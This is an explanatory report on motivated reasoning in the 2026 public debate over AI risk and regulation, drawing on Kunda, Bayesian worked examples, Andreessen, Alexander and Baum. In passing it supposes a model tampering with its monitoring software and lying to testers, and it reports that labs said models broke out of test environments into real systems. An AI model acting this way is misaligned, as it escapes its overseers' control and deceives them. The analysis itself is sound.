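# Motivated reasoning in the public debate over AI risk and regulation

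## What motivated reasoning is and what the AI regulation dispute is about

Motivated reasoning is thinking in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion biases how a person searches for, weighs or interprets evidence. Psychologists have studied it in arguments about capital punishment, gun control and climate change, and in everyday matters such as whether coffee drinkers accept that coffee is bad for them. In the public debate over artificial intelligence, people mostly raise it as an accusation. When people warn that AI systems could escape human control, critics reply that the warning suits their employer or the community they belong to. Those who doubt the warning are accused of doubting anything that might lead to regulation.

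Either charge may be true of some people and false of others. Both are hard to check because people's views of the danger and of the law would tend to be correlated even if nobody in the debate were biased.

### What people disagree about

The dispute mixes questions about how capable AI is and soon will be, whether people could lose control of it, and what governments should do. Capability and control are questions of fact, though hard ones. What governments should do also depends on values, such as how much useful technology people are willing to give up for more safety.

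Much of the disagreement about AI capability is over what powerful AI would do to the world once it existed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow such effects down. They place many AI chief executives in one corner, for believing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and expect people and organisations to determine how fast change happens. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which likened AI to electricity and the internet and criticised both utopians and doomsayers for treating it as a separate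 species.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In this report, the concerned camp are those who think this is a serious danger, and the sceptical camp are those who doubt it. Neither label implies a view on regulation. Someone can fear loss of control and still oppose a licensing law, perhaps because it would let less careful countries take the lead in AI. It is also possible to find the idea far-fetched but want strict rules because of fraud or surveillance.

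Proposed policies range from no new rules to a ban on some AI systems. Opponents of new rules hold that existing law on liability and fraud covers most real harms, and that companies can manage safety themselves. Supporters of disclosure and testing want developers to publish their safety practices and let outsiders examine their models. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has called for mandatory national safety requirements. A coordinated slowdown would go further, with developers holding back together so that none of them loses by holding back alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. The most detailed plan, from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, would give outside evaluators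 offices and laptops inside the labs and would have democratic governments seek cooperation even from authoritarian ones. Some campaigners want a ban on building systems above a certain level of capability, at least until somebody can show that people would stay in control of them.

These stances overlap (Amodei's slowdown includes a lot of testing), so "for or against regulation" is a crude way to sort people.

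### How a wish gets into reasoning

The modern account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which reviews decades of experiments. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, distinguished two kinds of motive. A person with an accuracy motive wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional motive wants a particular answer.

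Accuracy motives generally improve reasoning. Kunda describes an experiment in which people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their verdict to others relied less on the evidence they heard first. Being told this only after seeing the evidence made no difference, which suggests that the motive affects how people take in information rather than how they refine their answer afterward.

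On Kunda's account, people with directional motives try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. Their motives bias which facts and rules they recall, but they do not notice that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Psychologists call the result an "illusion of objectivity". In a study by Kunda and two colleagues, students who had learned that introversion leads to success produced more memories of their own introverted behaviour, and produced them faster, than students who had learned the opposite. The effect on how students saw themselves was limited, though, and extraverts in both groups still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

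Kunda also suspected that caring about accuracy might sometimes make a directional bias worse, because someone who works harder can build a better justification. Nobody had tested this properly by 1990, and it still isn't settled. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports some studies in which stronger scientific reasoning went with less bias, and others in which people used the same skills to rationalise. So the intelligence of people on both sides of the AI debate is poor evidence that they are free of motivated reasoning.

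Bias can enter at several points, and the evidence for them is uneven.

When people search for information, they generally prefer to read things that agree with them. Even clinical psychologists do this when making diagnoses. But the size of the effect varies a lot between studies, and people also read their opponents closely to rebut them. A sceptic who reads every AI safety report looking for flaws may be biased even though they aren't avoiding the evidence.

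*Memory.* Hutmacher and colleagues describe the average tendency to remember agreeable information better as small, and again very variable.

The clearest evidence of motivated reasoning concerns how people scrutinize research. In the classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they do not. Each group found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, citing respectable reasons such as small samples or missing controls. Both groups then said they had become surer of their original view, but this result is less reliable than the rest because it depends on people's own reports of how their minds had changed. Kunda points out that after reading just one study, before seeing any list of criticisms, everyone moved towards its conclusion.

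*Interpretation.* People can accept a finding and still choose the rule that decides what it means. In one experiment a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run was green. Most people who estimate the chance that the witness is right forget to ask how many of the city's taxis are green in the first place. People whom the experimenters told to answer as the green company's lawyer remembered to ask. (Perhaps they were simply thinking harder, as Kunda concedes.)

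Suppose a lab reports that a model lied to its testers. A reader concerned about AI risk may share the report without asking how often the model lied, while a sceptical reader may immediately check whether the testers' instructions invited the lie. If the lab had reported that the model never lied, the two might well swap roles, with the concerned reader asking whether the test was too easy. Checking the instructions is good practice in either case, but checking them only when the result is unwelcome would reveal a bias.

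### Why a belief about risk and a policy go together

Suppose a poll finds that people who think loss of control over AI is likely also favour strict rules. This correlation could arise in at least five ways, and only one of them is motivated reasoning in the sense people usually mean when they accuse others of it.

People may support or oppose AI regulation because of what they believe about the risk. Someone who thinks AI might escape human control has a reason to want testing or a slowdown, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has a reason to see the same testing as waste. Ideally, people would form their political views this way. If nothing else influences their views on regulation, new evidence about the danger should change those views.

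People's views on regulation may also influence their beliefs about the danger of AI. A person who dislikes regulation may come to doubt the danger it is meant to address, which psychologists call solution aversion. A person who already wanted to rein in technology companies may accept the danger too readily. A sign of this influence would be a belief about the danger that changes when only the proposed remedy has changed.

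Or a third factor, such as trust in institutions, may produce both the belief about risk and the policy preference. People who trust scientists and public agencies will tend to believe official reports about AI risk and expect a regulator to do a decent job. People who trust neither will discount the reports and fear the regulator. To an observer, it can look as if their policy preferences shaped their beliefs, when trust shaped both. Druckman and McGrath (2018) raise this problem for research on climate opinion in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. They argue that most of the data researchers had read as directional bias fit equally well with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible. They conclude that directional bias is very hard to identify, not that it is rare.

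People also choose jobs that fit what they already believe. A researcher who fears losing control of AI is more likely to take a job in AI safety, and one who finds that fear silly is more likely to start a company. Both then spend their days among colleagues who agree with them and share the same articles. If safety researchers are more worried than founders, that alone does not show whether their work changed their beliefs or they chose the work because of beliefs they already held.

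Finally, people may say things they do not believe because of the effect on others, which is a form of strategic communication. An executive might exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules, or play it down to keep regulators away, while privately thinking something else. China made this kind of accusation when it called the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", a description TechRadar examined in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Motivated reasoners, by contrast, are sincere, so evidence of strategic communication is not evidence of motivated reasoning, or vice versa, though critics often confuse the two.

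Several of these can apply to the same person. An engineer might join a safety team because she is worried, hear worrying results every day from people she trusts, own shares in the company, and adjust her message a little when she talks to a journalist.

### Disagreement without bias, in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how far evidence should move a belief, makes it possible to say more exactly what bias would be. In odds form it is one multiplication:

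posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is how probable they think a claim is before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1 to 1.

Suppose the claim is that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that it is true, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. A lab then finds that one of its models has tampered with the software that monitors it. Ana and Ben agree that such a finding is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (say, 60% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 3.

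| | Prior | Prior odds | Ratio applied | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Ben | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Ana, if biased | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

In the first two rows Ana and Ben still disagree, and neither is biased. The gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, although they read the same evidence in the same way. Polls can make such disagreements look worse. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines two people who put the probability of human-caused climate change at 33% and 1%. A study with a ratio of 3 raises their estimates to 60% and 3%. A pollster who asks only "do you believe it?" would record that the first person changed their mind and the second did not, although both adjusted their estimates by the right amount.

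In the third row, Ana treats the ratio as 1. She finds some reason to regard the tampering as uninformative and stays at 10%. This hardly matters if she does it once, but the error grows if she makes a habit of it. After five independent findings of the same strength, a fair-minded Ana would be at about 96% and Ben above 99%, so their different starting points would barely matter. The biased Ana would still be at 10%. Ben can make the same mistake in the other direction. A reassuring result with a ratio of one third should take him from 50% down to 25%, but if he dismisses it, he stays at 50%.

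A likelihood ratio of 1 does not prove bias. Ana may have read about the tampering last month and already counted it, so counting it again would be a mistake. Or she may distrust the lab for reasons unrelated to its findings. Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. Kahan uses this gap to separate two faults that people often confuse. In confirmation bias, a person weighs new evidence by what they already believe. In politically motivated reasoning, they weigh it by what their group believes. Because the group also shaped the person's prior, the two faults look the same to an observer.

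To separate the effect of what people want from the effect of what they already believe, researchers need to compare people who have the same prior beliefs but want different things. Kunda came close with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine but had nothing at stake, and among them heavy and light consumers did not show this difference. A more recent experiment by Celniker and Ditto, described by Hutmacher and colleagues, asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they wanted it, then had them rate the methods of a study with its results either shown or hidden. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. This still does not fully separate the two, since people may believe a policy works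 because they want it, or want it because they believe it works.

Some philosophers and psychologists think it is perfectly rational to examine unwelcome evidence harder, because if one's views rest on good reasons, evidence against them is more likely to contain a mistake. Others reply that the quality of a study does not depend on who likes its result, and that one's views may not rest on good reasons. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, but they do suggest a technique readers can try themselves. In a follow-up to the capital punishment study, asking people how they would have rated the same research if it had found the opposite removed the bias, while telling them to be objective had no effect on it.

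## The view that warnings about AI serve the people who give them

AI executives warn that their technology may endanger humanity but continue to build and sell it. Many people conclude that the warnings must somehow benefit the executives. Critics have suggested that the warnings advertise the product, that they draw attention away from harm AI already does, and that they lead to rules that keep competitors out. These charges come from people with very different politics, and evidence for one charge is not evidence for the others.

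### What the companies might gain

Some critics see warnings about AI as advertising, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case from the left in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He writes that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. He thinks the story props up the price of companies that have yet to show they can support themselves: "if you're building humanity's last invention, perhaps normal business metrics become irrelevant." Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with quite different politics, suspects the people giving the warnings of vanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he repeats a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt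 to claim credit for the sin."

Some critics charge that warnings about AI doom distract the public from more pressing problems. O'Sullivan describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their bathroom breaks, and moderators who watch violent videos all day so that AI can learn to filter them. "Such suffering is actual, while the superintelligence remains theoretical," he writes, yet governments set up task forces on the theoretical problem. The editors of the journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, writing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, quotes that sentence in order to answer it. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says the press's interest in doomsday diverts attention from a problem he considers deadlier, which is that American regulators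 no longer work.

In this debate, the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, usually takes the form Andreessen's essay gave it. He borrowed an old story from economics about Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed the legal bars. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He told a podcast that big companies want a market in which nobody can compete without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, as a precedent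 because the biggest banks grew bigger after it, though he does not ask whether they would have grown anyway.

Conservatives took up this accusation in September 2026, when leading Democrats began calling for AI laws. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes Hemingway, a conservative journalist, who thinks the people behind the alarm want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, sees a familiar strategy: "stoke fear, gain narrative control, increase the power of government". He grants that the hype contains a "kernel of truth", and would rather make AI companies liable for the damage they do. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) gives a libertarian version of the argument, blaming fear of superintelligence for making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".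 In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out, and worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking.

A critic can oppose the new rules without saying much about anyone's motives. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing law, with some changes, can handle AI, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. Lind distrusts both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI law.

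The left and right versions don't fit together well. O'Sullivan thinks the companies' pose as guardians of humanity requires "minimal regulation", while Andreessen thinks they want a lot of it. They could both be right if the companies want rules that burden their rivals much more than themselves. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "relatively toothless". That fits O'Sullivan's version better, because weak rules wouldn't keep competitors out.

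Reading a proposed rule is a better way to check for regulatory capture than guessing at motives. A licence required of every developer would burden start-ups most. But as O'Sullivan himself notes, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, put its heaviest duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so a small start-up would have escaped them.

Regulatory capture also doesn't show whether the danger is real. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was harmful. Andreessen accepts this, writing that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". He argues separately that the danger is imaginary.

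### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

The distraction charge is the easiest of the three to test, at least among ordinary readers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, registering their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then judged various outcomes, including catastrophe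 and immediate harms. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

Reading about extinction generally did not make people care less about bias or misinformation, which is evidence against the idea that worry about one danger uses up worry about another. In the first and third studies, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the smaller increase could be due to chance after accounting for the number of hypotheses.

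One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third study found no such drop, and its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

So ordinary readers do not seem to worry less about one AI risk because they worry about another. But O'Sullivan's complaint is largely about governments, universities and newspapers, which have fixed budgets and limited hours and pages. A minister who spends the day on superintelligence cannot spend it on warehouse surveillance, even if voters remain concerned about both. Showing people five headlines does not test whether institutions neglect one risk when they attend to another. Hoes claims less than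 the paper's title does, saying in a University of Zurich statement only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously and has many readers in the AI industry, answered all three charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calling them "clearly false".

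He begins with experts who have no company to promote. He cites a survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. He worked at Google until 2023, so he is a better example of someone who left an AI company than of someone who never worked for one. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

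This is good evidence against the idea that companies made up the danger to sell software. Alexander also asserts that people at AI companies are "no more likely to raise the alarm" than outsiders, but his support for this is weaker because he gives examples rather than rates. Warnings could also serve interests other than a company salary. Andreessen complains that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay people "to be doomers". O'Sullivan points to grants from the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Such grants might sway a researcher who lives on them, but they can hardly explain the views of half the researchers who present papers at large, general AI conferences.

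Alexander also considers what the executives believed before they became executives. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity with other people interested in AI safety, in a conversation that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The slowdown Amodei called for in 2026 therefore looks much like something he wanted in 2017, when at least one colleague saw no commercial use for it.

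Given that record, Amodei very probably did not invent the danger for profit. But his reasoning could still be motivated, since motivated reasoners believe what they say. People who expected early on that AI would be enormously powerful were also more likely than others to start AI companies, so founders would have long-standing worries whether or not those worries were well founded.

The convenient belief may also be that AI is dangerous, so careful people like us should build it first. That belief is very useful to anyone who owns an AI company, whereas the belief that AI is dangerous was of no use to Amodei in 2013. We cannot learn from the 2013 debate how he came to hold the more useful belief, if he does.

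In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, presses this point against Alexander. He compares two plans he has heard from people around the leading labs. One is openly nationalist and aims to dominate other countries by building powerful AI first. Under the other, which Alexander wants to keep available, the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin finds the second plan much wiser in tone, but he thinks that in practice the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". If he is right, someone who fears AI and someone who wants power would do the same work at the same company, and an outsider could not tell them apart by watching.

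Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September 2026 partly support him. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Strom reproduces a post by someone on the right who would like to "vaporize Anthropic". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it would have been strange for them to invite the threat of a ban.

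Still, companies do make bad bets. The charge that warnings serve as advertising also doesn't require a deliberate plan. If investors and engineers are drawn to companies that describe AI as world-changing, those companies will grow faster than rivals that make more modest claims, even if every founder is sincere.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

It is reasonable to ask what a speaker stands to gain from a warning. As Duncan puts it in a heading in his essay, "A reference check is not an ad hominem". How much the answer should matter depends on the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if it were true than if it were false.

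Suppose a disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.8 if AI were dangerous and 0.2 if it were not. The expert's warning is then 4 times as likely if AI is dangerous. An executive who gains from alarm would warn more readily in both cases, say with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, so the executive's warning is only 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous. Ana, who starts out thinking that loss of control has a 10% chance, should go up to 31% after hearing the expert but only to 14% after hearing the executive. Ben, who starts at 50%, should go up to 80% after hearing the expert and 60% after hearing the executive.

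The executive's warning is weak evidence of danger, and it would be evidence of safety only if executives warned more often when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. That might happen if companies that knew their products were lethal kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, but a critic who believes this needs to argue for it, and pointing out that the executive profits from alarm is not enough.

Several weak warnings can add up. If they are independent, four warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5, slightly more than the expert's. But warnings from executives who read one another's essays and court the same investors are not very independent.

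Ana can also learn from silence. With these numbers, the expert says nothing with probability 0.2 if there is danger and 0.8 if there is none. For the executive, who profits from alarm, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. Both ratios are one quarter, so the executive's silence should reassure Ana as much as the neutral expert's.

Andreessen and his allies deserve the same scrutiny. His firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups and built a political programme, in its own words, "to stand up for builders and innovators". It would have reason to call the danger imaginary even if the danger were real. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the campaign against people who warn about AI, though he agrees that the groups spreading the warnings are well funded and also deserve scepticism.

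All of this applies to claims that people have to take on somebody's word. A finding or an argument that others can check does not depend on its author's honesty in the same way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. The owners of those systems can confirm whether this happened. Companies choose which findings to publish, so a true result may be unrepresentative, but that is a reason to ask for the rest of the results. Andreessen's argument that AI, like a toaster, cannot have goals because it is not alive also deserves an answer on its merits, whatever he has invested in. Part of the answer is that the models that broke out did not have to be alive to enter systems nobody had meant them to enter.

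### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Some people have warned about AI at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Because the agreement tied money directly to not criticizing the company, his refusal is unusually clear evidence that he wanted to be free to speak.

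Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

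A warning is more informative when the person giving it stands to lose by it, because the prospect of loss puts off people who aren't convinced. Suppose an employee who would lose a fortune by warning does so with probability 0.4 if there is danger and 0.1 if there is none. Such employees speak up less often than they would with nothing to lose, whether or not there is danger, but a warning from one of them is four times as likely if there is danger as if there is none.

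Coxon's case is less clear than Kokotajlo's. He still owns OpenAI shares, which would presumably rise if alarm made AI look more valuable and fall if it led to a pause. He would have lost the same Anthropic shares if he had resigned quietly, so losing them is better evidence that he wanted to leave than that he believed everything he posted. He also became famous, which many people would enjoy.

Some employees of large companies will resign in alarm whether or not there is any danger. If one employee in a thousand would do so when there was none, a company with 5,000 staff would have five such employees, and the public would hear from all five and from very few of their colleagues. The number of people who resign, and how much they know, should therefore count for more than how dramatic any one departure is. Alexander says dozens of people have resigned this way.

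People who sincerely warn about AI can still be wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is hostile to the industry but accepts that the insiders' warnings are not "just marketing hype", adding that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". Nearly everyone in AI safety, he says, also belongs to the Rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area that was worrying about superintelligence long before much AI existed. If Karpf is right, an employee might be convinced mainly by friends, and would then be almost as likely to resign in alarm if there were no danger. If the probability of resigning is 0.4 when there is danger and 0.3 when there is none, the ratio falls to 1.3, however much money the employee gives up.

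Some of the most useful statements don't suit the speaker's own case. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Admitting to having no plan is harder to explain as advertising than claiming that the company's product is dangerously powerful. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which made his story less damaging. He also said that people there sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead. That is one insider's impression, but it describes the convenient kind of fear that worries Buterin.

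## The view that dislike of regulation drives the dismissal of AI risk

People worried about AI risk also accuse those who dismiss it of motivated reasoning. If AI systems might escape human control, governments would probably have to respond with strict rules, long delays or treaties, and people who hate such measures have a reason to hope that the danger is imaginary. Even someone with no financial stake in AI companies may believe that regulators usually do more harm than good, and would not welcome the news that only a regulator could prevent a catastrophe.

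Some of the remedies proposed in 2026 were severe enough to give people who dislike regulation a motive to dismiss the risk. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written safety rules. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill is easier to oppose if one thinks the danger is a fantasy, because an opponent who accepts that AI might escape control has to explain why nothing so drastic is needed.

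Nobody can know whether a ban is justified without first estimating the danger from AI. But people who find a ban obviously unacceptable may feel that they already know. They can then argue that a serious danger would justify a ban, that a ban is not justified, and that there is therefore no serious danger. This argument is logically valid, but it lets them reach the conclusion they wanted without looking at any evidence about AI.

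### Baum's forecast

Seth Baum, director of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described how this might happen on a large scale in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which somebody expresses in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Baum admits that the line between them is blurry, because one remark can serve both purposes and political interests can shape an honest person's doubts, "perhaps subconsciously". His concept of politicised scepticism therefore covers both strategic communication and motivated reasoning. In either case, he objects to reaching the conclusion before doing the analysis.

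Baum took his model from the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. He suggested that AI companies might similarly cast doubt on AI risk to protect their profits, and that people who dislike regulation might do so to protect their political programme. He cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who mostly held liberal views but tended to oppose government regulation.

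Baum also considered motives that have little to do with regulation. Academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, since extravagant promises had led to "AI winters" in which interest and funding fell. After a critical report in 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI. Public intellectuals might play it down to defend a story about the world. Baum's example was the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts about superintelligence fitted his account of human progress, though Baum said he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives.

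Baum expected politicised scepticism to work better for superintelligence than it had for tobacco. One reason was that the people best placed to judge the danger were also building the technology, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had also studied whether it caused cancer. Many computer scientists already had doubts, so a company would not need to pay anybody to express them. Experiments could not easily settle the question, because superintelligence did not exist and a decisive test might cause the catastrophe. Some AI companies also ran search engines and social networks, which gave them unusual influence over public opinion. In some areas of policy, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to regulate, so keeping a question open is enough to prevent a rule.

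Baum suggested that honest sceptics could turn down invitations to speak where others would use their doubts as a political tool. Researchers could work towards a consensus and publicise it, and people worried about AI could approach companies before they had settled on a policy. He advised anyone correcting a false claim to concentrate on the truth, warn readers before repeating the falsehood, and give a correct explanation in its place. In a companion paper, which he described in his *October Newsletter*, he put more weight on stopping misinformation before it spreads, because it is hard to correct afterwards. He took no side on superintelligence itself, and he allowed that politicised scepticism might do some good if it prevented harmful rules.

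### How the forecast has fared

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were all calling for more government oversight of AI. Nobody at a tobacco company did anything like this in the 1950s. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have reversed the strategy of cigarette makers, who kept insisting that the harm was unproven. He says the executives talk up catastrophes that have not happened, and he believes they do it to escape rules about the harm AI does now.

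Baum had mentioned this possibility and compared it to greenwashing, in which companies advertise their concern for the environment. His own figures gave some support for it, since only two of the 45 projects he knew of to build AI with general intelligence were dismissive of the risks.

Technology companies still sometimes cast doubt on evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2026, in litigation accusing Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, has called the risks of AI overblown. A slowdown would presumably cut Nvidia's sales, so he has the motive that Baum described. But Amodei and Altman also have a great deal of money at stake and they gave the opposite message, so we can't tell from an executive's financial stake in AI whether they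 will play down its risks or warn about them.

Baum's model fits political opponents of regulation better than it fits the industry. On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump put the idea in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's White House AI adviser until March, has blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop". In Baum's model, industry and ideologues cast doubt together, but in September politicians supplied most of the doubt, and the warnings they doubted came from the industry.

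Attacks on individuals have become more common. In 2018 Baum found hardly any. He described one by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and who apologised for it. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who fears superintelligence, listed insults that critics had used, including "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended him in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), although Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast. Marcus complained of lies about Coxon's career and of a thread that cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

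But people who want more regulation also belittle those who warn about AI risk. Bode, who wants regulators that work, put "AI researcher" in quotation marks when he wrote about Coxon and stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months". He did not mention Coxon's earlier years at OpenAI.

Some of Baum's other expectations have not really been tested. He thought academics would have more reason to protect their field if another AI winter came, but none has come. He worried about companies that control the media, but Musk, who owns the social network X, is among those asking for oversight, and Coxon's warning spread on X.

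Pinker has not changed his mind since 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he recalls the scepticism he expressed then and criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. He would be just as likely to hold the same view for eight years if he were protecting a story about progress as if he found his own arguments convincing.

### From the remedy to the risk

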